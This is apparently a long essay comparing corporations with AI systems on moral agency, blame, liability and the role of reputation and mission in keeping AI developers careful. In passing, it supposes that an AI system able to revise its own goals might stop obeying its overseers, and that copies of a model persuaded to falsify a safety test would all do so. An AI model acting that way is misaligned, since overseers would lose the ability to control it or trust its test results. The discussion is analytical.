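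Duties of design do not close every gap in responsibility. A bad practice can develop over decades without anyone choosing it, and a new manager who makes reasonable efforts to find such practices may still miss one. Individualists then have to say that something terrible happened and nobody was much to blame. This is uncomfortable but not absurd, as List's stampede shows. Sepinwall points out that wanting a company to be a moral agent does not make it one, and the feeling that somebody must deserve the remaining blame is weak evidence that somebody does.

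### Liability without moral agency

Some people want companies to count as moral agents because they fear that companies would otherwise escape the consequences of what they do. Hasnas compares a world in which companies bear moral responsibility with one in which they do not, and finds very little difference. Compensation does not depend on blame. A person who innocently receives stolen goods has to return them, and an employer has to pay for harm that its staff do at work even if it took every care in hiring them. Courts can award extra damages to make companies take more care, and regulators can set rules for every firm in a market without deciding whether firms are moral agents.

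Under this view, people could also keep criticizing corporations publicly. Shoemaker (2019) recounts that eleven workers were missing and presumed dead after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010. Critics could still call BP reckless, because the accurate criticism, of some hard-to-identify set of past and present employees, would rouse nobody.

Hasnas argues that only criminal punishment of the company as a whole depends on corporate moral responsibility, and he thinks such punishment is unjust because it hurts people who did nothing wrong. Arthur Andersen, Enron's accounting firm, survived when the leader of its Enron team pleaded guilty to obstructing justice, but it collapsed after the firm itself was indicted for the same offence, and more than 85,000 people around the world lost their jobs. Rönnegard's *Corporations are not people too* argues that prosecutors should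 concentrate on the culpable individuals, who would be easier to deter because they can experience punishment.

Some individualists would still penalize the company. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation* (2021), Sepinwall suggests damaging the company as an indirect way to punish the senior managers who deserve the blame. For example, the state could bar it from public contracts and so undermine the project those managers care about.

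The objection that punishing a company hurts innocent people is weaker than it first seems, because damages can hurt the same people. A billion-dollar fine costs shareholders as much as a billion dollars in damages, and damages large enough to bankrupt a firm would also put its staff out of work. Strudler himself thinks companies should pay for their managers' crimes out of their own funds, because shareholders accept that risk when they invest. The real difference between punishment and damages is that punishment condemns. Strudler argues that a guilty verdict against a company condemns either a thing that deserves nothing or thousands of people who were not involved, and leaves the public unsure who did wrong. *Skepticism About Corporate Punishment Revisited* replies that such objections can be met, and that punishing a company is not like the old practice of holding inanimate objects liable.

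If most forms of liability can do without corporate moral agency, the dispute over it may be a distraction. Sepinwall calls questions about the moral status of companies red herrings, because they leave people afraid either that a company will escape blame if it is not a moral agent or that it will be able to claim moral rights if it is. Lawmakers could avoid both problems by asking how a right or penalty would affect human beings. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* likewise recommends treating social responsibility as a political goal. Caulfield and Laufer (2019) complain that the criminal law's long search for corporate personhood has ended in a reluctance to use formal controls against serious corporate wrongdoing, but they also accuse scholars of avoiding serious engagement with the question.

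The case for setting the dispute aside is convincing for compensation and regulation, because neither depends on what anyone deserves. It is less convincing for trust, because trust in the full sense is possible only towards someone who can act for moral reasons.

### Trusting people rather than the company

When someone calls a company trustworthy, an individualist will want to know which people they mean. An individualist can accept that Dario Amodei's promise not to bend to pressure bound Anthropic in a legal or conventional sense, but will judge it as Amodei's own promise. Its value depends on his character, what he and his colleagues would gain by breaking it, and how long they will be in charge. A successor who abandoned it might be acting badly, but she would not be breaking a promise of her own.

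If only the people in a corporation are responsible, outsiders need to know about the individuals who make an AI developer's decisions. A history of careful releases is evidence about the people who were in charge of them, so it is much less useful once they leave. It also helps to know who can approve or stop a release, and whether those people earn a bonus if the model ships on time. A safety policy gives the public someone to hold responsible only if it names the executive who must approve each release, instead of saying that "the company" will decide.

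## How corporations and AI systems compare in motive and responsibility

People who worry more about powerful AI systems than about powerful companies often point out that companies are made of people. They could mean that a company has moral motives of its own, that the people in it do, or that one of these facts makes a company safer than an AI system. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. An individualist like Velasquez thinks that employees have consciences and companies do not, but he could still doubt that the employees' consciences make a company safe.

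### Corporations as artificial agents

Some writers, such as the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), argue that corporations are already a kind of artificial intelligence. Kuipers starts from a standard AI textbook, which defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors, such as a robot's cameras, and acts on it through actuators, such as a robot's motors. A corporation learns about the world and acts on it through its staff. Some of its knowledge is in databases and memos, but most is in the minds and skills of its members. It reaches conclusions through set business processes, or by having one person propose a decision and others check it against the company's goals.

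Kuipers argues that a large company is a different agent from even its most powerful member, citing Apple's firing of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. The example shows that Apple and Jobs were different agents, but not that Apple was anything more than the other senior people who wanted him out.

Kuipers does not think companies are much like human beings. He doubts that a company is conscious, and he argues that something that cannot feel shame or guilt has no conscience. Companies can also split, merge and own one another, and people can set up dummy companies to hide who is responsible. Competition tends to eliminate companies that fail to protect their wealth, so the survivors behave as if they had a drive to survive. Whether a robot has such a drive depends on how people design it.

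As a remedy, Kuipers suggests that a company might use its members' moral sense instead of subordinating it to profit. He compares this to Apple, which could not imagine a new product itself but could use Jobs's imagination. On this account, a company has no conscience beyond its members', and it can be organised so that their consciences have no effect.

Other writers have brought the comparison to a wider audience. In a 2017 talk, the science fiction writer Charles Stross described corporations as very old, slow AIs. In an essay the same year, the writer Ted Chiang compared companies to a hypothetical AI system that wrecks the world in pursuit of a trivial goal, because both pursue their goals without evaluating whether they are worthwhile. Chiang accepted that executives are capable of making that judgment, but he thought capitalism did not reward them for it. The political theorist David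 Runciman extended the comparison to states in his 2023 book *The Handover*, arguing that people had given power to artificial agents centuries before they built computers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone, objects that a company is limited by human minds. Hiring more people lets a company do more work, but each difficult idea still has to occur to one of them. A thousand ordinary chess players working together do not play as well as a grandmaster. An AI system need not have this limit. If Yudkowsky is right, we can learn little from centuries of governing corporations about whether governments could control a superhuman AI system, because officials and executives have always had the same kind of mind. But his objection is about ability, and Chiang's point was about motive. A company could pursue a goal that none of its staff would defend, even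 if it were no cleverer than they are.

### Whether an AI system could be responsible too

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List argues from this comparison that AI systems could one day bear moral responsibility. He treats a company as a special case of an AI system, one that runs on people instead of electronics. If a state counts as a belief or a goal only because of what it does, it should not matter whether it occurs in a brain, a computer chip or a committee. So if a company can meet the conditions for responsibility that he and Pettit set, List sees no reason in principle why a machine could not. He accepts that early AI systems fell far short of these conditions, and he does not claim that any existing system can give and respond to moral reasons as a person can.

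An anonymous reviewer of the paper objected that a company may respond to moral reasons only because its members do, and an AI system has no members. List replies that the system as a whole must respond to moral reasons, but it doesn't matter how. A company can rely on its staff and an ethics committee. Engineers could write moral rules into an AI system or train it on many examples of moral judgements. It is easier to check in advance that a system will follow written rules, but nobody has managed to write morality down completely, and training may come closer to human judgement.

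List's reply shows that human members are not the only possible source of moral understanding, but it doesn't show that engineers have found another. We already know that ordinary adults can understand moral reasons, so a company has access to that understanding if it listens to its staff. Anyone who claims that an AI system can understand moral reasons has to provide evidence. Fluent talk about ethics is weak evidence, because a language model may answer the same question differently depending on who asks it or how they word it.

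Many people would also say that a machine cannot be responsible because it has no free will. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

- It acts towards goals on the basis of something like beliefs and desires.
- It has more than one course of action open to it.
- Its beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does.

To find out whether a system meets these conditions, List asks whether people need to describe it as a chooser to explain its behaviour well. A thermostat fails this test because a simple mechanical account explains it just as well. A system might pass if it is too complex to explain in practice without mentioning its goals and options. He thinks companies arguably pass too.

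List argues that a computer described in terms of beliefs and goals may be able to do more than one thing, even though its circuits follow fixed rules and can only do one, because the same beliefs and goals are compatible with many different states of the circuits. He says much the same about human beings and their brains. Anyone who thinks free will requires the laws of physics to leave more than one future possible will reject this argument, but will then have trouble explaining how people have free will.

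List thinks responsibility requires more than free will. Great apes plausibly have free will in his sense, but they largely lack moral understanding. His argument therefore removes one reason to think an AI system could never be responsible, but leaves open whether any system is.

List's practical proposal does not depend on the answer. He argues that regulators should allow an autonomous AI system in high-stakes settings, such as medicine or warfare, only if the system or its legal representatives are fit to be held responsible for what it does. Regulators could also require assets or insurance to compensate victims. If nobody can make the system a moral agent, List suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays for any harm even if they took every care. He wants to prevent people from escaping the consequences of a risky decision by handing it to a machine.

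Another reviewer, whose comment List prints in a footnote, suggests a simpler route. An employer is often liable for its staff's negligence, which courts judge by an objective standard of reasonable conduct, without asking what the defendant was capable of. A court could likewise make an AI system's owner pay if the system acted unreasonably while serving the owner's purposes, whether or not the system understood anything. This fits the individualists' point that compensation doesn't require corporate moral agency. But it would only settle who pays, and the victims might still find that nobody deserved blame.

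### What the human members change

Manuel Velasquez first argued against the idea of corporate responsibility in 1983. In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) argue that corporations are a poor model for AI systems, because a corporation consists of agents and acts through them, while an AI system does neither.

Punishment can deter companies in a way that it cannot deter current AI systems. If a court fines a company, its shareholders lose money and have a reason to demand better supervision, and shareholders in other companies may do the same. Velasquez thinks this is unfair to innocent shareholders, but he and Bhargava accept that it can work. Punishing a current AI system deters none of its parts, because things like computer chips cannot feel punishment or fear it. They think that infecting a self-driving car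 with a virus because it killed someone would be about as productive as shooting arrows at the sky after a tornado.

An organisation's members also affect whether it can reform. Bhargava and Velasquez imagine a racist programmer who builds an AI system to approve mortgages, which then discriminates. The programmer later gives up his racist beliefs, but the system keeps discriminating. If all the members of a racist organisation gave up their racist beliefs, they argue, the organisation would change too, because the members would start to remove its racist policies.

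Replacing an organisation's staff may not be enough to reform it. A bank could have no racists left on its staff and still use a discriminatory lending rule from decades ago that nobody has thought to examine. A biased AI mortgage system can also be reformed, because the bank's staff can retrain it or switch it off. The main difference is that a company's own members can notice and fix a problem, whereas an AI system of this kind depends on people outside it to do so.

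Bhargava and Velasquez argue that having human members gives a company an excuse, because it can act only through them and cannot refuse what they decide. They compare the company to a person whose brain a wicked neuroscientist has altered so that she has to commit a crime. Nobody would blame her, and they think the company is in the same position in nearly every case. An AI system lacks this excuse because it does not act through anyone else. They conclude that it may be easier to argue directly that AI systems are responsible than to argue first that companies are.

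The comparison with the neuroscientist assumes that the members are outsiders who take control of the company. List and Pettit would say that directors who follow the company's procedures are making up its mind, and that they no more force its decision than a woman's own brain forces hers. It is also odd to treat an AI system as freer than a company. Its developers chose how to train it, and the programmer's prejudices determined what the loan system in the example does.

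Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, warns that giving AI systems legal personality could let their makers escape liability. He argues that a company's decisions can ultimately be traced to human agents and shareholders, while even the makers of an AI system may not understand why it acted as it did. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Chesterman objects that the maker of a self-driving car could then say that the car should pay, although the car might own nothing. He accepts that most legal systems could give AI systems legal personality, but he thinks that none should do so for now. He would prefer rules that make code traceable, impose strict duties of oversight and require money to be available for victims.

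Chesterman makes corporate decisions sound easier to trace than they often are, as the sinking of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* showed. A company always has human members who can be questioned, but perhaps none of them deserves the blame.

Another argument comes from international relations, where scholars often treat states as agents. The argument is that machines lack reflexive autonomy, the ability to question one's own purposes and adopt different ones. The directors of a tobacco company can ask whether it should sell cigarettes at all and decide to sell something else. A machine may be flexible about how to achieve a goal, but on this view it cannot ask whether the goal is worth having.

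The argument identifies something valuable that people can bring to a company, but not every company uses it. The directors of what Altner calls a one-dimensional valuer could question its main aim but would still have to follow it. It is also unclear whether people should want machines to have this ability. An AI system that could revise its own purposes might abandon a bad one, but it might equally stop obeying the people in charge of it.

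### How people assign blame

Philosophers disagree about whether companies and machines can deserve blame, but ordinary people may blame them anyway. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested in an experiment how readily people do so. They recruited 614 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and analysed the responses of the 513 who remained after they removed those who failed an attention check or answered too quickly.

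Each participant read one of 12 versions of a short story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was either a human employee, a subcontracting company called Jarvis Ltd., or a robot with artificial intelligence that could make its own decisions. Jarvis either knew about the pollution or did not. The season was either dry, so that many people became seriously ill, or rainy, so that nobody was harmed. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and wanted it.

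Jarvis's knowledge affected participants' judgements most. Participants thought it wrong to use the fertiliser knowingly, and whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot made no significant overall difference to how wrong they thought it. They blamed the company about as much as the human employee. They blamed the robot somewhat less, except when Jarvis knew nothing and nobody was hurt, where the difference was not significant. On Stuart and Kneer's statistical measure, knowledge had nearly six times as large an effect on blame as the type of agent.

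Participants were also about as willing to say that the company and the robot "knew" about the pollution as to say that the employee did. Stuart and Kneer thought people might be using the word loosely, so they also offered more cautious wordings, such as that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution. Participants didn't prefer the cautious wordings for the robot or the company.

Strangely, participants blamed the robot less when the pollution made people ill than when nobody was hurt. The difference was only just significant when the robot knew about the pollution, and not significant when the robot didn't know. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when real harm occurs, people start looking for a human who is truly responsible, whereas if nobody is hurt, blaming the robot has no downside. The experiment did not test this hypothesis.

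The results suggest that people can blame a company without thinking of it as a group of human beings, since participants treated the robot in much the same way. But the study used only one story, and the name Jarvis may have encouraged participants to picture a person in all three versions. As Stuart and Kneer acknowledge, the study also cannot establish who deserves blame, so people might be wrong to blame the robot or the company.

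### The comparison feature by feature

The table compares a large company with the kind of AI system developers now sell. Both vary widely, so each entry describes the usual case.

| Feature | Corporation | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Source of goals | Founders, directors, owners and the law set them, and members can argue for changing them | Developers set them through training, and users add instructions |
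| Access to moral reasons | Members understand them, and procedures can bring them into decisions | Training can teach it to discuss and apply them, but whether it understands them is in dispute |
| Feeling | Probably none of its own, but its members feel guilt and fear | No good evidence of any, according to Chesterman |
| Ability to be punished | Courts can fine it or close it, and people feel the loss | Its owner can alter it or switch it off, but Bhargava and Velasquez think nothing in it feels a sting |
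| Members who can refuse or disclose | Many, though they may risk their jobs | None, although developers can train the system itself to refuse |
| Speed | Large decisions often take weeks or months | It can act in seconds, and many times over |
| Copying | Creating a new legal entity is easy, but finding and training staff is slow | Developers can run identical copies wherever they have enough computing power |
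| Inspecting the reasoning | Investigators can read documents and question witnesses, who may lie or forget | Engineers can record and rerun its calculations, but they often cannot interpret them |

The ability to refuse is probably the most important thing that human members add to a corporation. If a manager tells ten employees to falsify a safety test, she needs all ten to keep quiet, and each has their own conscience. A developer can train an AI system to refuse the same request, and it may refuse more reliably than a frightened employee would. But ten copies of the system do not make ten independent judgements, because an argument that persuades one copy to falsify the test will probably persuade the others.

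Mistakes by AI systems are harder to contain because the systems act quickly and can be copied. Chesterman points out that a trading algorithm can wipe a trillion dollars from markets in minutes. A corporate board usually has to tell other people to carry out a terrible decision, which gives them time to object and outsiders time to find out. This delay protects the public even if nobody at the company has scruples.

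It is less clear whether corporations or AI systems are easier to inspect. Outsiders can ask an executive why she approved a product, but they cannot examine her brain to see whether she is telling the truth. Researchers can look directly inside an AI system. List describes a study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual components of language models that reliably tracked places and dates. But finding where a model represents New York is much easier than finding out why it approved a loan. Researchers also need access to the model, which its developer may not give them.

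List discusses a proposal to fit AI systems with an "ethical black box" that, like an aircraft's flight recorder, would let investigators reconstruct a decision after an accident. Company minutes and emails serve a similar purpose, but the people who write them know that a court may read them.

### Whether the people make a company safer

Moral people make a company safer only if their consciences can affect what it does. Someone has to know what is happening, recognise that it is wrong, and be able to stop it or tell someone who can. In the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster, better consciences would not have helped, because the loading officer lacked information and the captains who wanted warning lights had no authority to have them installed.

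Even if a company can have moral motives of its own, as Björnsson and Hess think, those motives do not make it safe. A company might sincerely care about safety and still care more about releasing a product before its rivals. An AI system with moral motives, if there were one, might likewise care more about some other goal.

A company may be safer than an AI system for reasons unrelated to morality. If a greedy company takes a year to build a dangerous factory, the courts have a year to stop it, whereas a well-meaning AI system could repeat a mistake in thousands of places before anyone noticed. Yudkowsky's point about human minds also supports this view, because regulators can usually understand what a company is planning. But an AI system that only looks for tumours on X-rays is less dangerous than many companies, even though it has no conscience. The comparison depends on what each can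 do and who can stop it, as well as on what motivates it.

The public cannot choose between an AI company and its machine, because the company builds the machine and decides how to use it. Staff can act on their consciences when they decide how to train an AI system, how long to test it and whether to release it, but commercial pressure is likely to be strongest on those same decisions. A company may not always have human staff, however. Kuipers imagined one, perhaps in finance, with no human workers or even shareholders. It could still own property and sign contracts, but it would have no employee who could refuse an order.

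## The case that reputation and mission keep companies honest

Even a company without a conscience might behave well if bad behaviour hurt its business enough. Optimists argue that it usually does, because customers, investors and staff can abandon a company that cheats or endangers people, and a company that expects to operate for decades has a lot to lose. Some add that many owners and managers want to do good for its own sake and will give up profit to do it. If these arguments are right, an AI developer might take enough care even where no law requires it to.

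### Friedman on profit within the rules

The best-known defence of profit-seeking is the economist Milton Friedman's essay *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), published in The New York Times Magazine. Friedman argued that an executive is an employee of the company's owners and must run it as they wish, which generally means earning as much profit as possible within "the basic rules of the society". He counted both law and ethical custom among those rules. At the end of the essay he gave a narrower condition, that a business should increase its profits so long as it competes openly and freely, "without deception or fraud". The essay's often-quoted headline, that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits, omits these limits.

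Friedman's main argument is that an executive who spends company money on social causes is spending other people's money. Suppose an executive spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's own interests justify. The money comes from shareholders through lower returns, from customers through higher prices, or from workers through lower wages. Friedman thought the executive was in effect taxing these people and deciding how to spend the proceeds, which is a government's job, and no one had elected him to do it. The executive might also do it badly, since skill at making and selling a product doesn't make anyone an expert on inflation or poverty. And he might not be able to keep doing it, because shareholders could fire him and customers could go to less scrupulous rivals. Friedman didn't object to a sole owner spending his own money on good causes.

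Friedman also recognised that good behaviour is often profitable. A company that employs much of a small town may spend money improving the town because this helps it to attract staff and reduces theft. He thought it hypocritical to call such spending "social responsibility", but considered the spending itself entirely justified.

Friedman defended profit-seeking under a set of rules, so his argument offers little reassurance about AI where no rules exist yet. A developer might have to choose between releasing a model now and testing it for another three months, when no law requires the tests. On Friedman's view, its executives may delay if this protects the company's profits, if the owners want them to, or if ethical custom demands it. But custom has had little time to form around a technology this new. For problems like pollution, Friedman expected the political process, rather than executives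 acting on conscience, to decide how much companies should do.

### Shareholders who care about more than money

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, accept that managers should serve shareholders but deny that shareholders want only money. Some shareholders buy electric cars because they worry about global warming, or pay extra for fair trade coffee that tastes no better. Hart and Zingales ask why a shareholder who would spend $100 of her own money to prevent $120 worth of pollution would not want her company to do the same.

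Friedman's followers would say that a company should make money and let its shareholders give it away. Hart and Zingales agree when the issue is charity, because shareholders can donate as easily as the company can, but disagree when the profit is inseparable from the harm. Their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass shootings. Shareholders could spend their dividends on campaigning for gun control, but it might be more efficient for Walmart to stop selling the magazines. Similarly, an AI developer's shareholders could not use their dividends to undo the release of a dangerous model.

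In their numerical example, a company can make $100 without polluting, or $150 while doing $60 of damage to outsiders. The clean option is better for society by $10. A shareholder with a vote would weigh the extra $50 of profit against the $60 of damage. She would vote for the clean option only if a dollar of harm to a stranger mattered to her more than five-sixths as much as a dollar of profit. Few investors may care that much about strangers. But if the damage were $500, she would only need to care just over one-tenth as much. Shareholders with only a slight concern for strangers might therefore vote against risking a catastrophe, provided they believed the risk was real.

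Shareholders' good intentions may still have no effect if someone else can buy the company. Suppose a clean company is worth $100, and a bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for it and threatens to pay less to anyone who holds out. Each small shareholder knows that her own decision is very unlikely to change the outcome, so she sells, even if she would have voted against the takeover. The bidder then switches to the dirty option, which raises the company's value to $150, and gains $30. An ethical bidder can't profit by doing the reverse, because she would have to pay $150 for the dirty company and it would be worth only $100 once she cleaned it up. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift". They think changes in American takeover law and practice have made it less serious, but that it may persist because many boards believe they have a duty to maximise the share price.

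Hart and Zingales's preferred remedy is to let shareholders vote on company policy. *The New Corporate Governance* later described a dramatic increase in shareholders' engagement on environmental and social issues, sometimes in favour of actions that might reduce a company's market value. This remedy is weak at AI developers such as Anthropic, where ordinary shareholders cannot win a vote, so the public has to rely on the preferences of whoever holds control.

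Hart and Zingales also qualify the common claim that competition drives out good behaviour. If rivals push prices so low that a company cannot cover its costs without polluting, its shareholders have less profit to lose by refusing to pollute, so more of them may vote to refuse. However, refusing then means closing down, and shareholders may choose to pollute to keep the company open. If its only rival pollutes, closing may also leave that rival with the whole market. They leave open whether it is acceptable to do something bad because others would do it anyway.

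### How reputation can make honesty pay

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked whether reputation could keep a company honest if its managers cared only about money and no court would enforce its promises. In their model, customers cannot check a product's quality before buying it, so a company can charge for high quality but supply low quality. If it does, all its customers find out and never buy from it again. They showed that the company will stay honest only if the future profits it would lose are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

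A simplified version of the model can allow for cheating that stays hidden. Suppose a company earns a profit of π in each period while customers trust it, and can gain an extra G by cheating once. With probability d, customers discover the cheating and leave for good. The company values a dollar in the next period at δ dollars today, where δ is less than 1 because the company could earn interest on money it has now and may not survive to the next period.

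If the company keeps its customers' trust, its profits from the next period onwards are worth δπ + δ²π + δ³π and so on, which adds up to δπ/(1 − δ). Cheating loses all of this with probability d. The company therefore stays honest if

G ≤ dδπ/(1 − δ).

With π = 10, δ = 0.9 and d = 0.5, future profits are worth 90 and the expected cost of cheating is half of that. The company will resist any temptation up to 45, or four and a half periods' profit. The limit changes sharply with the company's circumstances:

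| Circumstances | π | δ | d | Largest temptation the company resists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient company, victims are customers | 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 45 |
| Patient company, victims are not customers | 10 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 4.5 |
| Impatient company, victims are customers | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Patient company with thin profits, victims are customers | 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 9 |

When the victims are not customers, the limit falls by nine-tenths because customers who were not hurt have less reason to notice the harm or to leave. A company that fears it will not survive also has less reason to protect its reputation, even if it is just as likely to be caught. An AI developer that thinks the next year will decide which company leads the field may be in that position.

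Klein and Leffler showed that customers who want reliable quality have to pay more than it costs to produce. In a perfectly competitive market the price falls to the cost of production, so a company has no future profit to lose and will always cheat, even if every customer is certain to find out. Adam Smith noticed something similar in the eighteenth century, when he wrote that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workers because people trusted them with precious metals. Spending on a brand can also reassure customers, since the company cannot recover the money if the brand becomes worthless.

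The most a company can lose through its reputation is its future profits, which are worth 90 in the first example, however much harm it does. If an AI model could cause damage many times greater than its developer's value, the developer's interest in its reputation would not reflect the full risk.

A sincere mission could make up some of the difference. Klein and Leffler assumed that managers place no value on honesty. If managers would give up 20 rather than do a particular harm to strangers, they would resist a temptation of up to 24.5 in the second case in the table, instead of 4.5. A mission therefore matters most when reputation is weakest. However, outsiders can see a company's profits much more easily than they can see how much its managers would sacrifice.

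### Losses after fraud and after pollution

Economists have tested the reputation argument by measuring how far a company's share price falls when news of its misconduct comes out. Part of the fall reflects the fines and lawsuits that investors expect. If the company lied about its finances, another part corrects a price that was too high. Researchers treat the rest as lost reputation, meaning the future profits that investors expect the company to lose because others will buy less from it or demand better terms.

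Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 companies that faced US federal enforcement actions for financial misreporting begun between 1978 and 2002. On average, these companies lost 38% of their market value when the misreporting became public. About two-thirds of the loss came from damaged reputation and only 8.8% from expected legal penalties, while the remaining quarter corrected the inflated share price. For every dollar a company had added to its market value by misreporting, it lost that dollar and about three more, of which $2.71 was lost reputation. The reputational loss was larger at companies that relied more on unwritten understandings with the people they dealt with, as Klein and Leffler's theory predicts.

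These are heavy penalties, but 585 companies risked them. Managers may have expected to gain personally from a fraud whose cost would fall mainly on shareholders, or to escape detection. The study covers only companies that the authorities caught. Karpoff and colleagues estimated very roughly that 40% of offending companies are caught, by comparing the number of enforcement actions with the number of companies that corrected their published accounts. The market also had help from the law, which required these companies to keep accurate books, and from federal agencies, which investigated them. The study is therefore good evidence that reputation can add greatly to legal penalties, but weaker evidence that it could replace the law.

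The result for pollution was very different. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that companies' losses were about as large as their legal penalties, so lost reputation could explain little of the loss. The details here come from a summary of the same title by Mirova, an asset manager. The economists collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and measured share prices over the two days around the first press report. Prices fell by an average of 1.69% when allegations were first reported and 1.58% when formal charges were announced. Known penalties averaged 2.26% of the company's market value, compared with an average fall in the share price of 0.62%. After excluding cases that the press first reported at settlement, the economists estimated that lost reputation made up about a fifth of the fall, but this estimate was not statistically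 distinguishable from zero.

Fraud and pollution differ in who gets hurt. An investor who learns that a company has lied about its profits has good reason to expect more lies. But a customer of a paint factory that poisons a river still gets good paint, and may never hear about the river. Armour, Mayer and Polo, in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, report that earlier studies found small and statistically insignificant reputational losses when the victims were the public at large.

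Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the original analysis and confirmed that polluting companies suffered no significant reputational penalty on average. With more recent data, they found smaller falls in share prices and, again, no significant reputational penalty on average. Wehrly worked on both studies, so the second was not fully independent. Flammer (2012) found that share prices fell on news of environmentally harmful conduct, such as a release of hazardous waste, and rose on news of initiatives such as recycling programmes. Investors might have expected fines, so the falls do not contradict the other studies. Expected fines do not explain the rises as easily, and the rises suggest that investors see some commercial value in a good environmental record.

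Some harms from AI resemble fraud in this respect, while others resemble pollution. If an AI model corrupts a business's files, the business can cancel its contract with the developer. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients may have no contract to cancel. The comparison with pollution may be too pessimistic, because a business might reasonably fear that a model dangerous to strangers could also harm the business. But the evidence gives little reason to expect customers to punish a developer as severely for harming outsiders as for harming them.

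### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders hoped to get AI companies to compete on safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and they have a reason to match practices that attract talented staff. Anthropic also publishes analyses of risk, which are meant to help the public oversee the industry.

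Amodei's most specific example is recruitment. He says many candidates have joined Anthropic because they admired one of its responsible practices. When one accepts an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He says once a few candidates have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, but gives no examples. He compares these forces to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate them because they are decentralised and often implicit.

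This could strengthen the effect of reputation where it is weakest. A cyberattack's victims may have no way to punish the developer, but an engineer who cares about them can refuse to work there. If the developer needs her skills, it then has a reason to protect people who aren't its customers. The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is mainly Amodei's own account, which doesn't name the practices or the companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on his blog, thezvi, points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices. Rivals may therefore overestimate how much the practices matter to recruits. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

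Rival companies' safety frameworks, which set out the risks a developer tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold, offer more public evidence of whether companies copy one another. Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, notes that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework share structural features with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. But he suggests that similar regulatory pressure may have produced the similar policies, in which case Anthropic may not have caused the others to act. The evidence of copying would be stronger if rivals adopted a practice before any government showed interest in it, or soon after losing recruits over it.

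In autumn 2026 Anthropic voluntarily and unilaterally committed to embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI then made the same commitment. The sequence suggests that Anthropic influenced OpenAI, although both companies were also under public and political pressure, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with leading AI companies, called for similar steps. Mowshowitz reports that neither company has given evaluators all the access it promised, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property. A company can therefore match a rival's promise without either of them fully keeping it.

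Rivals can also copy a company that lowers its standards. Dubach cites a Time report that Anthropic replaced its main safety pledge with a non-binding framework. If recruits and customers don't object when the most safety-conscious developer relaxes a rule, its rivals have less reason to keep their own.

Amodei also accepts that a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, but that being ahead accelerates the field. Mowshowitz thinks the harm from this acceleration outweighs the benefit. He argues that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, to lead the race to the top, and so encourages its rivals to do both. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he sees little benefit in having everyone adopt them sooner if dangerous systems also arrive sooner. He adds that a company could set an example from second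 place. Amodei agrees that this works to some extent, but says it is less powerful than leading.

Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree partly because it is unclear what would have happened without Anthropic. If other companies would have built equally capable models at about the same time, Anthropic did little to speed up the field, and any improvement in their safety practices had almost no downside. If Anthropic brought those models forward by a year, the public had a year less to prepare for them. Anthropic's record cannot settle this, because nobody can observe what would have happened had it never been founded. The two also disagree about how much good practice can achieve. Amodei believes that careful developers can make the risks very small, whereas Mowshowitz thinks he asserts this without arguing for it. If nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent system, every developer could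 adopt the best available tests and still build something uncontrollable.

Dubach suggests comparing how quickly safety practices and capabilities spread between companies. He thought the evidence up to May 2026 showed capabilities spreading faster, though he offered no measurements. He also thought the most likely outcome was that safety would become a handicap and Anthropic would lose ground to less constrained competitors. That did not seem to have happened by November, when Anthropic's shares began trading and investors valued it at more than $2 trillion. A developer can evidently become very valuable while promoting itself as careful, but its valuation doesn't measure how careful it is. A more valuable company has more to lose from a scandal, though it may also gain more by releasing its next model early.

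Amodei does not claim that the race to the top is enough. He describes the commercial race to the bottom as "very real", and he spends much of his essay proposing legislation, including mandatory audits and limits on how fast AI systems may improve themselves. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

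## The case that competition and unpaid harms defeat good intentions

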